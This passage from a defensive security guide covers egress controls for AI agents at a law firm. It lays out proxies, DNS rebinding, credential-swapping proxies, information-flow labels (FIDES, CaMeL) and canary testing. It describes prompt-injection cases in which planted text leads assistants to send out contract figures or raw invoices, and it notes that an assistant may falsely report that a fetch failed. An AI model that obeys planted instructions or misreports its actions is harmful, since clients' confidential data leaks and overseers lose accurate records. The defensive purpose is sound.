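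Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend having the model name an event and the application build the address. Similarly, the court agent could have Claude choose a court from one to eight and the firm's program supply the address.

Some agents need to reach an internal service. Codex blocks private addresses by default, even when a permitted name resolves to one, and a wildcard does not override the block. A developer has to name the local address exactly or turn on `allow_local_binding`, which opens private destinations more widely. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, OpenAI turns that setting on for its own developers so that Codex can work with programs on their computers. The law firm's agent does not need an internal service, so the firm should leave the setting off.

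#### Connecting to the address it checked

A domain's owner can change the answer to a lookup within seconds. In DNS rebinding, the first lookup returns a public address, which passes the check, and a second returns an internal address, which the program then contacts. The pseudocode avoids the second lookup by connecting to the address it has just checked.

OpenAI calls Codex's check against DNS rebinding "best-effort" and says that preventing rebinding completely would require connecting to the same address that was checked. If an attacker might control the DNS answers, OpenAI advises also limiting egress at a lower layer, such as a firewall.

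Docker's *Network policies*, which documents an earlier version of its sandboxes, describes a different gap, in which hosts that the administrator had explicitly allowed were exempt from the address check to improve speed. The owner of an allowed host, or someone who had taken over its DNS records, could therefore point it at an internal machine.

#### Repeating the checks on redirects

If the court's site redirects the agent to another page, the proxy treats the redirect as a new request. Otherwise a permitted site could send the agent to an unlisted host or an internal address. The proxy should also drop any credential it attached for the first host.

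*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) similarly advises MCP server developers not to follow redirects by default and to check the address at the moment of connection. Syed cites public reports of request forgery in a widely used MCP server for fetching pages and in Microsoft's server for controlling a browser. The document is one person's draft from June 2026, not a standard, and expires on December 3, 2026. Its advice is still sound, because without these checks a single redirect or changed DNS record can bypass the host list.

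### What decryption adds and what it costs

A proxy that only relays encrypted traffic cannot read the request, so it depends on the host name that the program supplies at the start of the connection. To decrypt traffic, the proxy presents its own certificate to the program in the sandbox and opens a second encrypted connection to the site. The sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate authority, the issuer that vouches for those certificates.

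| | Host names only | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The name given when the connection opens | That name and the one inside the request |
| Method and path | Hidden | Can be limited |
| Credential | Hidden | Can be checked or replaced |
| Domain fronting | Usually undetected | Detected by comparing the two names |
| Programs that accept only one certificate | Work | Fail without an exception |
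| Who can read the content | The program and the site | Also whoever controls the proxy |

Codex's "limited" network mode permits only HTTP methods meant for reading, but an encrypted tunnel hides the method unless the proxy decrypts the traffic (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Network Proxy*). An administrator who wants a read-only limit on ordinary encrypted sites therefore needs decryption.

#### Replacing credentials

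Decryption also lets the proxy keep real credentials out of the sandbox. The agent's code receives a placeholder, and the proxy swaps it for the real key when the request goes to the right host. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes open-source software that does this. Anyone who takes over the sandbox gets placeholders that work only through the proxy.

The law firm can use this method for the translation service it refused earlier. The proxy would replace the key in every request with the firm's own, so the judgment would go to the firm's account no matter which key the agent's code supplied. The proxy also has to refuse keys in other parts of the request if the service accepts them there.

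A proxy that decrypts traffic can also search outgoing content for secrets. Gupta's *egress control for ai agents* suggests looking for access keys, encoded text in unexpected places and unusually large requests. Limiting request size is the most dependable of these checks, since Rahman and Kim's tests showed that a model can easily disguise a secret.

#### Privacy and maintenance

A decrypting proxy handles the agent's requests as readable text and may hold several real credentials. If someone steals the private key of its certificate authority, they can impersonate any website to the sandbox. Gupta advises companies to decide in advance what the proxy will log and how long to keep the records.

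The loss of privacy depends largely on whose traffic the firm decrypts. The court agent's requests contain public pages and material the firm already holds. A lawyer's browser traffic may also include medical appointments and online banking, so the firm should decide separately whether to extend decryption to the whole office.

A proxy that decrypts traffic needs regular maintenance. Every program in the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate, and some programs keep their own list of trusted authorities. Others use certificate pinning, which means they accept only a particular certificate, so decryption breaks them. Docker's earlier sandboxes let an administrator turn off decryption for the hosts these programs connect to. The proxy still checked the host and port of those connections, but it couldn't supply credentials or detect domain fronting.

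Vercel limits these drawbacks by decrypting traffic only for hosts whose rules require it. It creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and discards it when the sandbox stops. This approach is sensible for a firm that uses one translation service and the sites of eight courts. The firm's proxy would decrypt traffic to the translation service, which needs a credential, and relay the courts' pages without decrypting them, unless a court's site shares a network where domain fronting is possible.

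### Sending Claude's fetches through the firm's own server

The firm's proxy cannot check a fetch that starts on the AI provider's servers. A company that builds its own assistant can leave out the provider's fetch tool and supply one that runs behind the proxy. In the Claude Desktop set-up for other model providers, an administrator can do the same by adding a line to an MCP server's entry in `managedMcpServers`:

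```json
"replacesBuiltinTools": { "WebFetch": "fetch_page" }
```

A fetch then works as follows:

1. Claude asks for a page using Web Fetch, as before.
2. Claude Desktop sends the page's address to the `fetch_page` tool on the company's server.
3. The server decides whether to contact the host, requests the page and follows any redirects it accepts.
4. The server returns the page as text, and Claude Desktop adds it to the conversation.

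With this line in place, `coworkEgressAllowedHosts` no longer applies, and the company's server does all the filtering. According to Anthropic, that includes deciding whether to contact private addresses and redirect targets. An empty list no longer blocks everything, though an administrator might assume it does. A server that accepts any address could expose the firm's document store to any page that gets Claude to request it.

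`fetch_page` is safest when it does little more than pass each request to the egress proxy. The proxy already checks names, addresses and redirects, so the firm has only one set of checks to maintain. The tool can also run on a machine that has no route to the document store.

Some of Claude Desktop's own controls still apply, such as a rule that users must approve each fetch. If a rule blocks a particular site or requires approval for it, every fetch fails unless the server reports the page's final address in `destination_url`. If administrators try to remove the arrangement by deleting only the `replacesBuiltinTools` line, Claude can still call `fetch_page` as an ordinary connector tool.

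This arrangement moves only Web Fetch. Hooks, local MCP servers and unsandboxed shell commands can still contact hosts that `fetch_page` would have refused.

### The perimeter firewall as a second layer

The perimeter firewall can limit these remaining routes. It also helps when the proxy has a flaw, provided the firewall does not depend on the same software or configuration. When Claude Desktop itself fetches a page in Chat or Cowork, the fetch succeeds only if both the application's list and the company's network permit the host.

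For the court agent and the fetch server, the firm's firewall needs only a few rules:

- The sandbox may contact the proxy and nothing else.
- The fetch server may receive requests from Claude Desktop and may open connections only to the proxy.
- The proxy may open encrypted web connections to the internet and use one approved name server, but it may not contact other machines in the office.
- The firewall blocks everything else from these machines.

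If an attacker gets the proxy to accept an internal address, the third rule stops the connection. The firewall works regardless of which host name the agent requested, so DNS rebinding does not bypass it. Syed similarly recommends operating system or container limits that do not depend on the application's checks.

The two layers can also work in sequence. Docker's *Configure an upstream proxy* explains that Docker can apply a sandbox's policy and then forward its traffic to the organisation's own proxy. Sign-in to that second proxy happens on the host, so the sandbox never holds the credential.

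The firewall's rules for laptops have to be broader because the assistant needs some connections. For example, Claude Desktop has to reach the model's host, so a hook on the same laptop can reach it too. If that host serves many customers, the hook could use another customer's key. A firewall that filters only by address or host name cannot prevent this, so the firm would have to disable hooks or use a decrypting proxy to check the key.

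Blocking `api.anthropic.com` can also stop Claude Code's own fetch tool from working in Code sessions. Before each fetch, the tool queries that host to check whether the page's domain is on Anthropic's blocklist, and the fetch fails if there is no response. A company that does not want to disclose these domains to Anthropic can turn off the lookup with `skipWebFetchPreflight`.

Some traffic on a company's network may bypass its web proxy. When Claude Science installs software from a company's package mirror, it contacts the mirror directly. Anthropic notes that these connections do not appear in the proxy's logs, so a firewall rule has to cover them separately.

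### Choosing the proxy software

The Files API leak came through a proxy that Anthropic had written. Anthropic contrasts this proxy with gVisor and seccomp, two standard Linux isolation tools that withstood well-resourced attackers long before AI agents existed. A law firm has far fewer security engineers than Anthropic, so it has even more reason to use existing software.

However, a mature proxy with the same host list would also have let the files out unless it checked the credential. Proven software mainly reduces other errors, such as misreading a host name or treating an empty list as permission. Claude Code's local proxy had both flaws within its first six months.

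Smokescreen has the strongest record of the open-source options here. It handles most of Stripe's outbound traffic, and stack.watch's *Stripe Smokescreen* lists two published vulnerabilities in 2022 and none since. MITRE's *Smokescreen SSRF via deny list bypass* describes one of the two, which affected versions before 0.0.3. The lack of later advisories can mean that few people have looked for flaws, but years of use at a payments company make that less worrying.

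An administrator still has to configure Smokescreen carefully. Only its "enforce" policy blocks unlisted hosts, while "report" allows them with a warning and "open" allows everything. Its host rules apply to the name as written in the request, so under "open" a program can reach a forbidden host by using its IP address. A client's own list also overrides the global list of forbidden hosts.

| Software | What it offers | What to check first |
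|---|---|---|
| Smokescreen | Host lists for each client and a check for internal addresses | It relays encrypted traffic, so it cannot limit paths or replace keys |
| iron-proxy | Decryption and replacement of credentials | How the firm will protect the real keys and the certificate authority |
| httpjail | Rules written as short programs | Whether the current version still permits all DNS |
| Apache Magpie's gateway | A simple host list | Whether the network blocks programs that ignore it |

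Names in the documentation can mislead even experienced administrators. In the earlier Docker guide, "Allowlist mode" permitted everything except listed destinations and "Denylist mode" blocked everything except listed destinations, the opposite of what most people would expect. New sandboxes started with the permissive policy, so a firm that kept Docker's defaults would have blocked internal addresses but left the rest of the internet open.

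For the court agent, the firm could run Smokescreen with the "enforce" policy and the eight courts' host names. Translation would require a second, decrypting proxy, with its own keys and certificates to protect. If the firm translates only a few judgments a month, having a lawyer attach the translations by hand is cheaper and leaves less to maintain. Someone also has to follow security advisories and install updates. If nobody at the firm can do that, the hosted agent with its short host list is the better choice.

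## Separating private data from web access and asking for approval

Host lists and proxies limit where a request can go. A company can also limit what a request can carry by keeping private data out of any session that can reach the open web. Such a session has no private data to leak, even if an attacker finds a flaw in the proxy.

### Two sessions with a person in between

The simplest arrangement uses two sessions. One can read company files but has no search, fetch or browser tools, and its code has no network access. The other can use the open web but has no connector to company files. Nothing passes between them unless a person copies it.

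An employee who wants to compare a supplier's page with a contract would copy the prices from the web session into the file session and ask for the comparison there. If the copied text included a hidden instruction, the model might follow it, but it would have no tool for sending the contract's figures out.

Copying text from a company file into the web session is riskier than copying web text into the file session. Company text is exposed as soon as it enters the web session, because the model may put any of it in a query or a web address. The employee should therefore type a fresh question there instead of pasting in a clause from the contract. Web text can distort an answer, or lead the assistant to damage files if it can edit them, so the file session should normally have read-only access.

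Features that automatically carry data between sessions can undo the separation. In the July 2026 finding on Claude, the leaked details came from memories of earlier chats, so the web session must not draw on memories from the file session. Anthropic also warns that a malicious instruction planted in a product's memory, a connected folder or the saved state of a scheduled agent loads again each time the agent starts.

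### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a general limit for designers. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only with a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but C includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, as well as sending data out.

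Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that reads untrusted web content and has access to the user's private details. To limit what it can change or send out, the assistant asks before booking anything and opens only addresses that trusted sources returned. A research assistant that reads untrusted content and can send information out instead runs in a browser without the user's saved sign-ins.

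An agent can also change properties partway through a session. It might browse the web first, then lose external communication before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent, because restoring communication later would let the agent send out what it had read.

Meta says the rule does not prevent an agent from making mistakes or giving false information in its answers. A user may also confirm a warning without reading it, and an agent that works in the background may have nobody to ask for approval.

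It can also be hard to tell whether a session has property A. A law firm's document store is private, but it holds letters and evidence from opposing parties, any of which could contain planted instructions. A session that reads those files has both A and B, so it must lose all of C, including the ability to send email as well as web search.

### Labels that travel with the data

Using two sessions is inconvenient when a task needs both private data and web content. Information-flow control lets one session handle both by tracking where each piece of data came from. A program outside the model labels the data, combines the labels when the data is combined, and checks them before each tool call.

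In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give data a two-part label. The first part records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. The second part lists who may read the data. If the people in set *S₁* may read one document and those in *S₂* another, only people in both sets (*S₁* ∩ *S₂*) may read a text derived from both documents. A tool may send that text only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

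Applied to the supplier's page and the contract, the rules work like this:

| Step | Label on the conversation afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The employee asks for the comparison | Trusted; anyone may read | No tool call yet |
| 2. The assistant fetches the supplier's page | Untrusted; anyone may read | Allow: the request contains only public data |
| 3. The assistant reads the contract | Untrusted; only the employee and the finance team may read | Allow: the contract stays inside the company |
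| 4. Text on the page leads the model to request a stranger's address with contract figures in it | Unchanged | Refuse: the stranger is not a permitted reader |
| 5. The assistant answers the employee | Unchanged | Allow: the employee is a permitted reader |

The program would refuse the request in step 4 even if the model had disguised the contract figures, because everything the model writes after step 3 inherits the contract's label.

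For the same reason, the program refuses some harmless requests. If the supplier's page links to a separate page of delivery terms, the assistant has to fetch both pages before it reads the contract.

Labels can also prevent accidental leaks. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an assistant that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex confidential sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. The assistant reads both messages, so what it writes next is limited to people who may read both: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The program stops the assistant from replying to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in on the figures, the assistant could send the reply.

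The starting labels matter as much as the rules. Costa and colleagues normally treat the user's message as trusted and public. That default would wrongly label a takeover target's name as public when a lawyer types it, and would wrongly trust a stranger's prompt when an employee pastes it in, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

### FIDES and CaMeL

Once untrusted or private data enters a conversation, the assistant can do much less. FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, delays these restrictions by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. It stores the text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read and summarise the text. Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the "dual LLM pattern".

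The main model sometimes needs information from the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. An attacker can still make that answer wrong, but can't use it to pass an instruction to the main model.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with GPT-4o as the model. These are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack:

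| Tasks | No defence | Label checks only | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The undefended assistant carried out 152 planted instructions. With label checks it carried out none, whether or not the program hid untrusted text. The main benefit of hiding the text was therefore to recover lost tasks, which it did in three of the four task groups. Some failures were deliberate refusals, such as when a banking task required following a file's instructions. Others occurred because GPT-4o confused the variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%, so current models should lose fewer tasks to confusion.

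CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from emails and web pages, and the interpreter labels each fact with its sources and permitted readers. A hostile page can affect which branch of the program runs but cannot add a step.

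CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks an assistant completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its label checks on, it blocked every attack and completed 37.5% of tasks, about half as many as with them off. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59 but did not stop every attack. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test set-up, so its own developers might have got better results.

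#### What the guarantees leave out

FIDES guarantees that private data does not flow directly to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. The assistant's choice of tools may still reveal something to an observer, just as a choice among approved addresses can reveal something to an attacker. Neither system ensures that a summary is accurate, since the second model can treat a false statement on a page as true.

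CaMeL came without a proof that its label tracking is complete, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in it. CaMeL labels a variable only when the program changes it. If a secret determines whether the change happens, an unchanged variable also reveals the secret, but CaMeL leaves it marked as public. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language that tracks labels at every step, and they verified its guarantee with a proof checker. Attacks on an agent written in this language succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had changed the file.

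Labels can also get lost between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its data policies off. One agent summarised database records and included the summary in its instructions to another. The second agent treated the whole message, including an instruction that an attacker had planted in the database, as the user's request and emailed private data to an outside address. The researchers prevented this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. A scheduled job that pastes one session's output into another session's prompt would have the same weakness as the original set-up.

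Much of the protection seems to come from planning before reading. Without label checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through, compared with 152 for the undefended assistant. *SPA* (2026), which extends label tracking to agents that keep data between requests, reports that only 0.4% of attacks succeeded against a plan-first agent without label checks. Adding the checks reduced this to zero, but the share of completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. A company that handles confidential files may accept that loss for a few sensitive jobs, but probably not for everything its staff do.

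Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to label checks because they credit the undefended assistant for actions that a real company would make a person approve, while requiring the protected one to finish without help. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by showing the model the labels so that it can take them into account when planning. It completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions overall.

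#### Using labels in practice

Microsoft has included FIDES as an experimental feature in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a connector to client files, the checks will allow those files to be sent out. A developer should therefore label every tool before turning the feature on, and test that private data triggers a refusal.

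### Connectors and shared places

A write through a connector is egress if anyone outside the permitted group can see the result. An assistant that adds a client's figures to a shared page discloses them to everyone who can open the page, even if the company's own document service hosts it. Changing a file's sharing permissions has the same effect without moving the file. A firewall cannot distinguish these actions from ordinary use of the service.

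Assistants can leak private data even without planted instructions. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested assistants that outsiders had invited to contribute to a shared document. The assistants treated the invitation as normal teamwork and wrote private information into the document. The leak rate was 52.2% with a defence that relied on the model's judgement. A program outside the model that checked every write and share reduced the rate to 0.5%.

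OpenAI ranks the actions of connected apps by exfiltration risk, for administrators who choose apps for Lockdown Mode users:

| Action | OpenAI's rating | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Read or write in an untrusted app | High | The app's operator may receive the data |
| Write in a trusted app with broad or uncertain visibility | High | An attacker may be able to see the result |
| Write in a trusted app with limited visibility | Medium, but riskier than a read | The list of people who can see it may be wrong or may change |
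| Read in a trusted app | Medium | It supplies private data that another tool could leak |
| Read from an index that the administrator manages | Medium | It makes fewer live requests but can still expose private data |

OpenAI rates none of these actions as low risk. Even a read sends data out, because the connector's operator receives the search terms. The operator of a remote connector can also change how the connector behaves after the company has approved it. For connectors outside its reviewed directory, Anthropic recommends a first run with fake data.

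### What people approve

When a task needs private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, the usual safeguard is to ask a person for approval. Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file change, shell command and network request, and they approved about 93% of these prompts.

Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets Claude work freely inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. This reduced the number of approval prompts by 84%. Anthropic does not report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The sandbox helps either way, because it limits what Claude can do without a prompt.

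OpenAI designed ChatGPT's link check to interrupt the user only when a request might pass information from the conversation to a third party. The user then only has to decide whether to disclose the information shown on the screen.

#### A test of four prompts

The wording and layout of an approval prompt can affect the user's decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an assistant send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the assistant to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`. The assistant then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

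The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups and showed each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each group saw a different kind of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
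| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. It is less certain that stating the consequence helped, because the adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Office workers might do worse, since they rarely see unsafe requests and have less reason to expect them. Approval is therefore a useful extra check, but not a security boundary.

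#### What the prompt must show

Hossain and colleagues' design, together with Microsoft's advice on showing who would gain access, suggests that a prompt should contain:

- the user's original instruction, word for word;
- the exact data, tool and recipient, taken from the program's records and not from the model's description;
- the combined effect of the earlier steps, such as "This file contains raw invoices and will go to the auditor";
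- the names of any people who would gain access to the data;
- the evidence for these statements, including anything the program could not determine.

If any of these details change after the user agrees, the program should ask again. It should also use readable names. A sample policy in Microsoft's post identifies the new readers by ID number, which would mean nothing to most users.

#### Who should decide

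Users can answer questions about people and content they know, such as whether a client may receive a particular summary, but most cannot tell whether a host forwards visitors elsewhere or what a shell command does. Developers are a partial exception, which is why Anthropic considered approval prompts workable for Claude Code but wanted fixed limits for Cowork. An administrator should decide on hosts, connectors and sandbox exceptions, since they can investigate each one once instead of leaving every user to guess.

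Asking users to trust a whole document can reduce the number of prompts. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains ten tasks, and the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But any hidden instruction in the email is then trusted too. The two successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent exploited a similar step, although the agent's own plan, not a user, marked the file's contents as trusted. Prudentia does not offer a similar shortcut for private data. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the recipient and the situation, so users should approve each one separately.

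### Two accounts for the law firm's litigators

The law firm's litigators need both live court pages and client files. Claude's roles apply to a person rather than to a single chat, so a litigator with web search and the document store connector has both in every chat. The firm could ask litigators to turn search off before opening a client file, but that would not enforce the separation.

The firm can enforce the separation with two Claude organisations. In the files organisation, the owner turns off web search, both browsers and network access for code, and allows only the connector's read tools. Cowork stays off until the IT manager has tested whether its fetch tool still works there. The research organisation has search and fetch but no connectors. Litigators get accounts in both, and the deal lawyers only in the files organisation. If the firm uses tenant restrictions, it has to allow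 both organisations in them.

Using two accounts means the firm has to pay for a second set of subscriptions and litigators have to switch between them. A lawyer could still upload a client file to the research account, so the firm needs a clear rule against that. Lawyers already decide what they may reveal about a client, so they are qualified to decide what information to move between the accounts.

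The firm can set up a similar division in Copilot by turning web search off in Work mode and leaving it on in Web mode. The IT manager should test whether text can pass from one mode to the other within a conversation.

The court agent can use Meta's one-way switch. The firm's program fetches the eight courts' pages, closes the sandbox's network access and only then loads the case file. Claude compares the pages with the case file offline, and the program collects the report. Nobody has to approve anything during the morning run.

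For the remaining actions, the firm divides the decisions like this:

| Action | Who decides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Email a summary to a client | The lawyer on the case | The prompt shows the recipient, the text and the files it came from |
| Write to a workspace shared with another firm | The lawyer on the case | The prompt names everyone who can read it; otherwise the program refuses |
| Add a connector or a permitted host | The IT manager | A trial with fake data comes first |
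| Run a command outside the sandbox | Nobody | The assistant does not offer the option |

If the firm later allows Cowork, it should also remove unnecessary approval prompts. The firm's custom connector does not label its read tools as read-only, so lawyers would have to approve every file that Claude opens. The connector's developer can add the labels after checking that those tools cannot change or share anything. Lawyers would then see a prompt mainly when Claude is about to write or send something.

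## Testing the controls and monitoring requests

For most of its limits, the law firm still has only documentation as evidence. Its inventory lists network access for code as "off", but the firm hasn't tried to send a request from that code. Two tests can supply the evidence. A boundary test sends a forbidden request directly through a tool or sandbox, without leaving the model to decide whether to send it, and checks whether the request arrives. A behaviour test gives the assistant a task, sometimes with harmless planted instructions, and counts how often it tries to send a request.

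The IT manager can't tell from a refusal in chat whether the egress controls work. If Claude replies that it can't open a blocked page, the tool may be missing, or the model may have declined. If the model declined, a differently worded request might succeed, as Rahman and Kim found with GPT-4o. Claude may also wrongly say that it could not open a page when the page's server has already received the address.

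### Setting up a canary host

A canary host is a server that the tester runs to record every request it receives. The firm can rent a small one outside its own network. If the canary were inside the network, a block on private addresses could stop the request and make the setting being tested appear to work even if it didn't. The canary should log the time, the sender's network address and the full path of each request. If the firm also runs the name server for the canary's domain, it can detect DNS lookups that get out even when the connection fails.

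Each attempt needs its own address, such as `https://canary.lawfirm.example/cowork-fetch-off-07`. The path identifies the test, and a new address prevents a cache from returning a stored copy. The tests should use only invented data.

An empty log is useful only if the canary would have recorded a request. The IT manager should therefore first open the canary from a phone to check that it records requests, then send a request by the route under test with its setting on. If the phone's request appears in the log but the second request does not, something else is blocking the route, and an empty log with the setting off would not show that the setting works.

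### Running the boundary test

The court agent is the easiest to test because the firm can run a short program in its sandbox with no model involved. If the agent runs behind the firm's own proxy, the program should try these requests:

| Request from the sandbox | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The canary, while it is on the host list | Arrives |
| The canary, after its removal from the list | Nothing arrives |
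| The canary by its numerical address | Nothing arrives |
| A permitted test host that redirects to the canary | Only the test host receives a request |
| A lookup of a name under the canary's domain | Nothing reaches the name server |
| A direct connection that ignores the proxy | Fails |

The firm should repeat these requests after a restart, and again with the proxy stopped, when all of them should fail. Claude Desktop with another model provider shows why failures need testing. If a company distributes its proxy settings in a script, the Cowork virtual machine downloads its own copy each time it starts. Anthropic warns that if that download fails, the machine connects directly until its next start and shows no warning. A firewall rule that blocks direct connections prevents this.

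The firm cannot call Claude's hosted search and fetch tools directly, so Claude has to make the request. The IT manager pastes in the canary's address, asks Claude to open it and checks which tools Claude called. If the setting was on and Claude called no tools, Claude declined the request, and the IT manager has to try again. If the setting is off, the tool should be missing.

#### Where Cowork's fetches start

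The canary can also fill in the row that the firm marked "unknown", where Anthropic's two accounts disagree about whether the egress setting covers Cowork's web fetch. The disagreement is not a recent mistake, since Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* already described fetches in June 2026 as running on the laptop, under that setting.

The IT manager turns "Allow network egress" off, leaves web search on and asks Cowork to open the canary from a new session on a test laptop. There are three possible results:

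- A request arrives from one of Anthropic's addresses. The fetch runs on Anthropic's servers, and the egress setting does not stop it.
- Nothing arrives, but a request does arrive once egress is on. The setting covers the fetch.
- A request arrives from the laptop's address. The fetch runs on the laptop and the setting fails to stop it, which would contradict both accounts.

Anthropic says that when the virtual machine is unavailable, code stops with the message "workspace unavailable", but Cowork's file and web tools keep working. A failed shell command therefore would not show whether the web tools are blocked.

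### The law firm's test table

In this table, a "hit" is a request in the canary's log, and "record" marks a result that the IT manager must determine by testing. The old-session column covers a session that was already open when someone turned the setting off.

| Route and platforms | On | Off | Never set | Old session | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in chat: web, desktop, phone | Hit if the canary is permitted | No hit | No hit in a new Enterprise organisation | Record | A hit while off |
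| Code in Cowork: Mac, Windows | Hit if the canary is permitted | No hit | No hit in a new Enterprise organisation | May still hit | A hit from a new session while off |
| Web search: web, desktop, phone | Search call in the transcript | No search call | Record | Record | A search call, whatever Claude's answer says |
| Web fetch in chat: web, desktop, phone | Hit from Anthropic's servers | No hit | Record | Record | A hit while web search is off |
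| Web fetch in Cowork: Mac, Windows | Hit | Record for each of the two settings | Record | Record | A hit while both web search and egress are off |
| Built-in browser: Mac, Windows | Hit from the laptop | No hit | Hit | Record | A hit while off |
| Claude in Chrome: Mac, Windows | Hit from the laptop | No hit | Hit if the extension is installed | Record | A hit while off |
| Computer use: Mac, Windows | Hit when Claude clicks a link | No hit | No hit | Record | A browser opens the canary |
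| Document store connector, write tools: every Claude application | Test file changes | No change | Record | Record | The test file changes |
| Local MCP servers and desktop extensions: Mac, Windows | Hit from a test extension or server | No hit | Extensions: no hit; servers: record | Record | A hit while the key is false |
| Copilot web search: each Copilot application | Query in Copilot's logs | No query | Query | Record | A query while off |
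| Copilot Cowork browser tasks: Edge | Hit if browsing policy permits the canary | No hit if policy blocks it | Record | Record | A hit on a blocked host |
| Images and links in answers: every application, including phones | No setting found | Not applicable | Record | Not applicable | A hit when the answer appears |

Testing three values, two session ages and three platforms for each of 13 routes would take 234 tests, although many of the combinations do not exist. The IT manager can start with the values the firm uses, in new sessions on one Mac and one Windows laptop. The manager should test "never set" in a trial organisation or on a spare laptop, because clearing a live setting could open a route to client files.

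### Measuring behaviour

For a behaviour test, the firm creates an invented client file and a web page of ordinary court news. The page also contains an instruction for AI assistants to do something harmless, such as opening the canary. The tester asks for a summary in a new session each time and records whether the assistant called the tool and whether a request reached the canary. If the limit works, no requests reach the canary, though the assistant may still call the tool often. The tester also uses a copy of the page without the instruction to measure how often the assistant contacts the canary without being told to.

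#### The 3/*n* bound

Suppose that a leak occurs with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials with no leak is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

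| Trials with no leak | 3/*n* | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After 300 clean trials, the firm can say that the leak rate for those attacks is below 1%. One leak in 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%. Even 1% may be too high for client files, because at that rate 100 encounters with similar pages would have a 63% chance of producing at least one leak.

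A small test can reveal a serious problem. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, 24 of 25 runs leaked data, which puts the leak rate for that prompt above roughly 80%, even allowing for chance. But if all 25 runs had been clean, the true rate could plausibly still have been as high as 11%.

The bound does not apply to other attacks. Running one page 300 times tests only one wording, and Rahman and Kim's results varied widely between paraphrases of a single attack. If the firm instead runs 30 differently worded pages ten times each, runs of the same page will tend to have the same result, so the cautious bound for a new wording of the same sort is 3/30, or 10%.

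A boundary test does not need hundreds of repetitions if the check is deterministic. A single request that crosses the boundary is a failure, and varying the platform, session and proxy state is more useful than repeating the same request.

### What Claude's records contain

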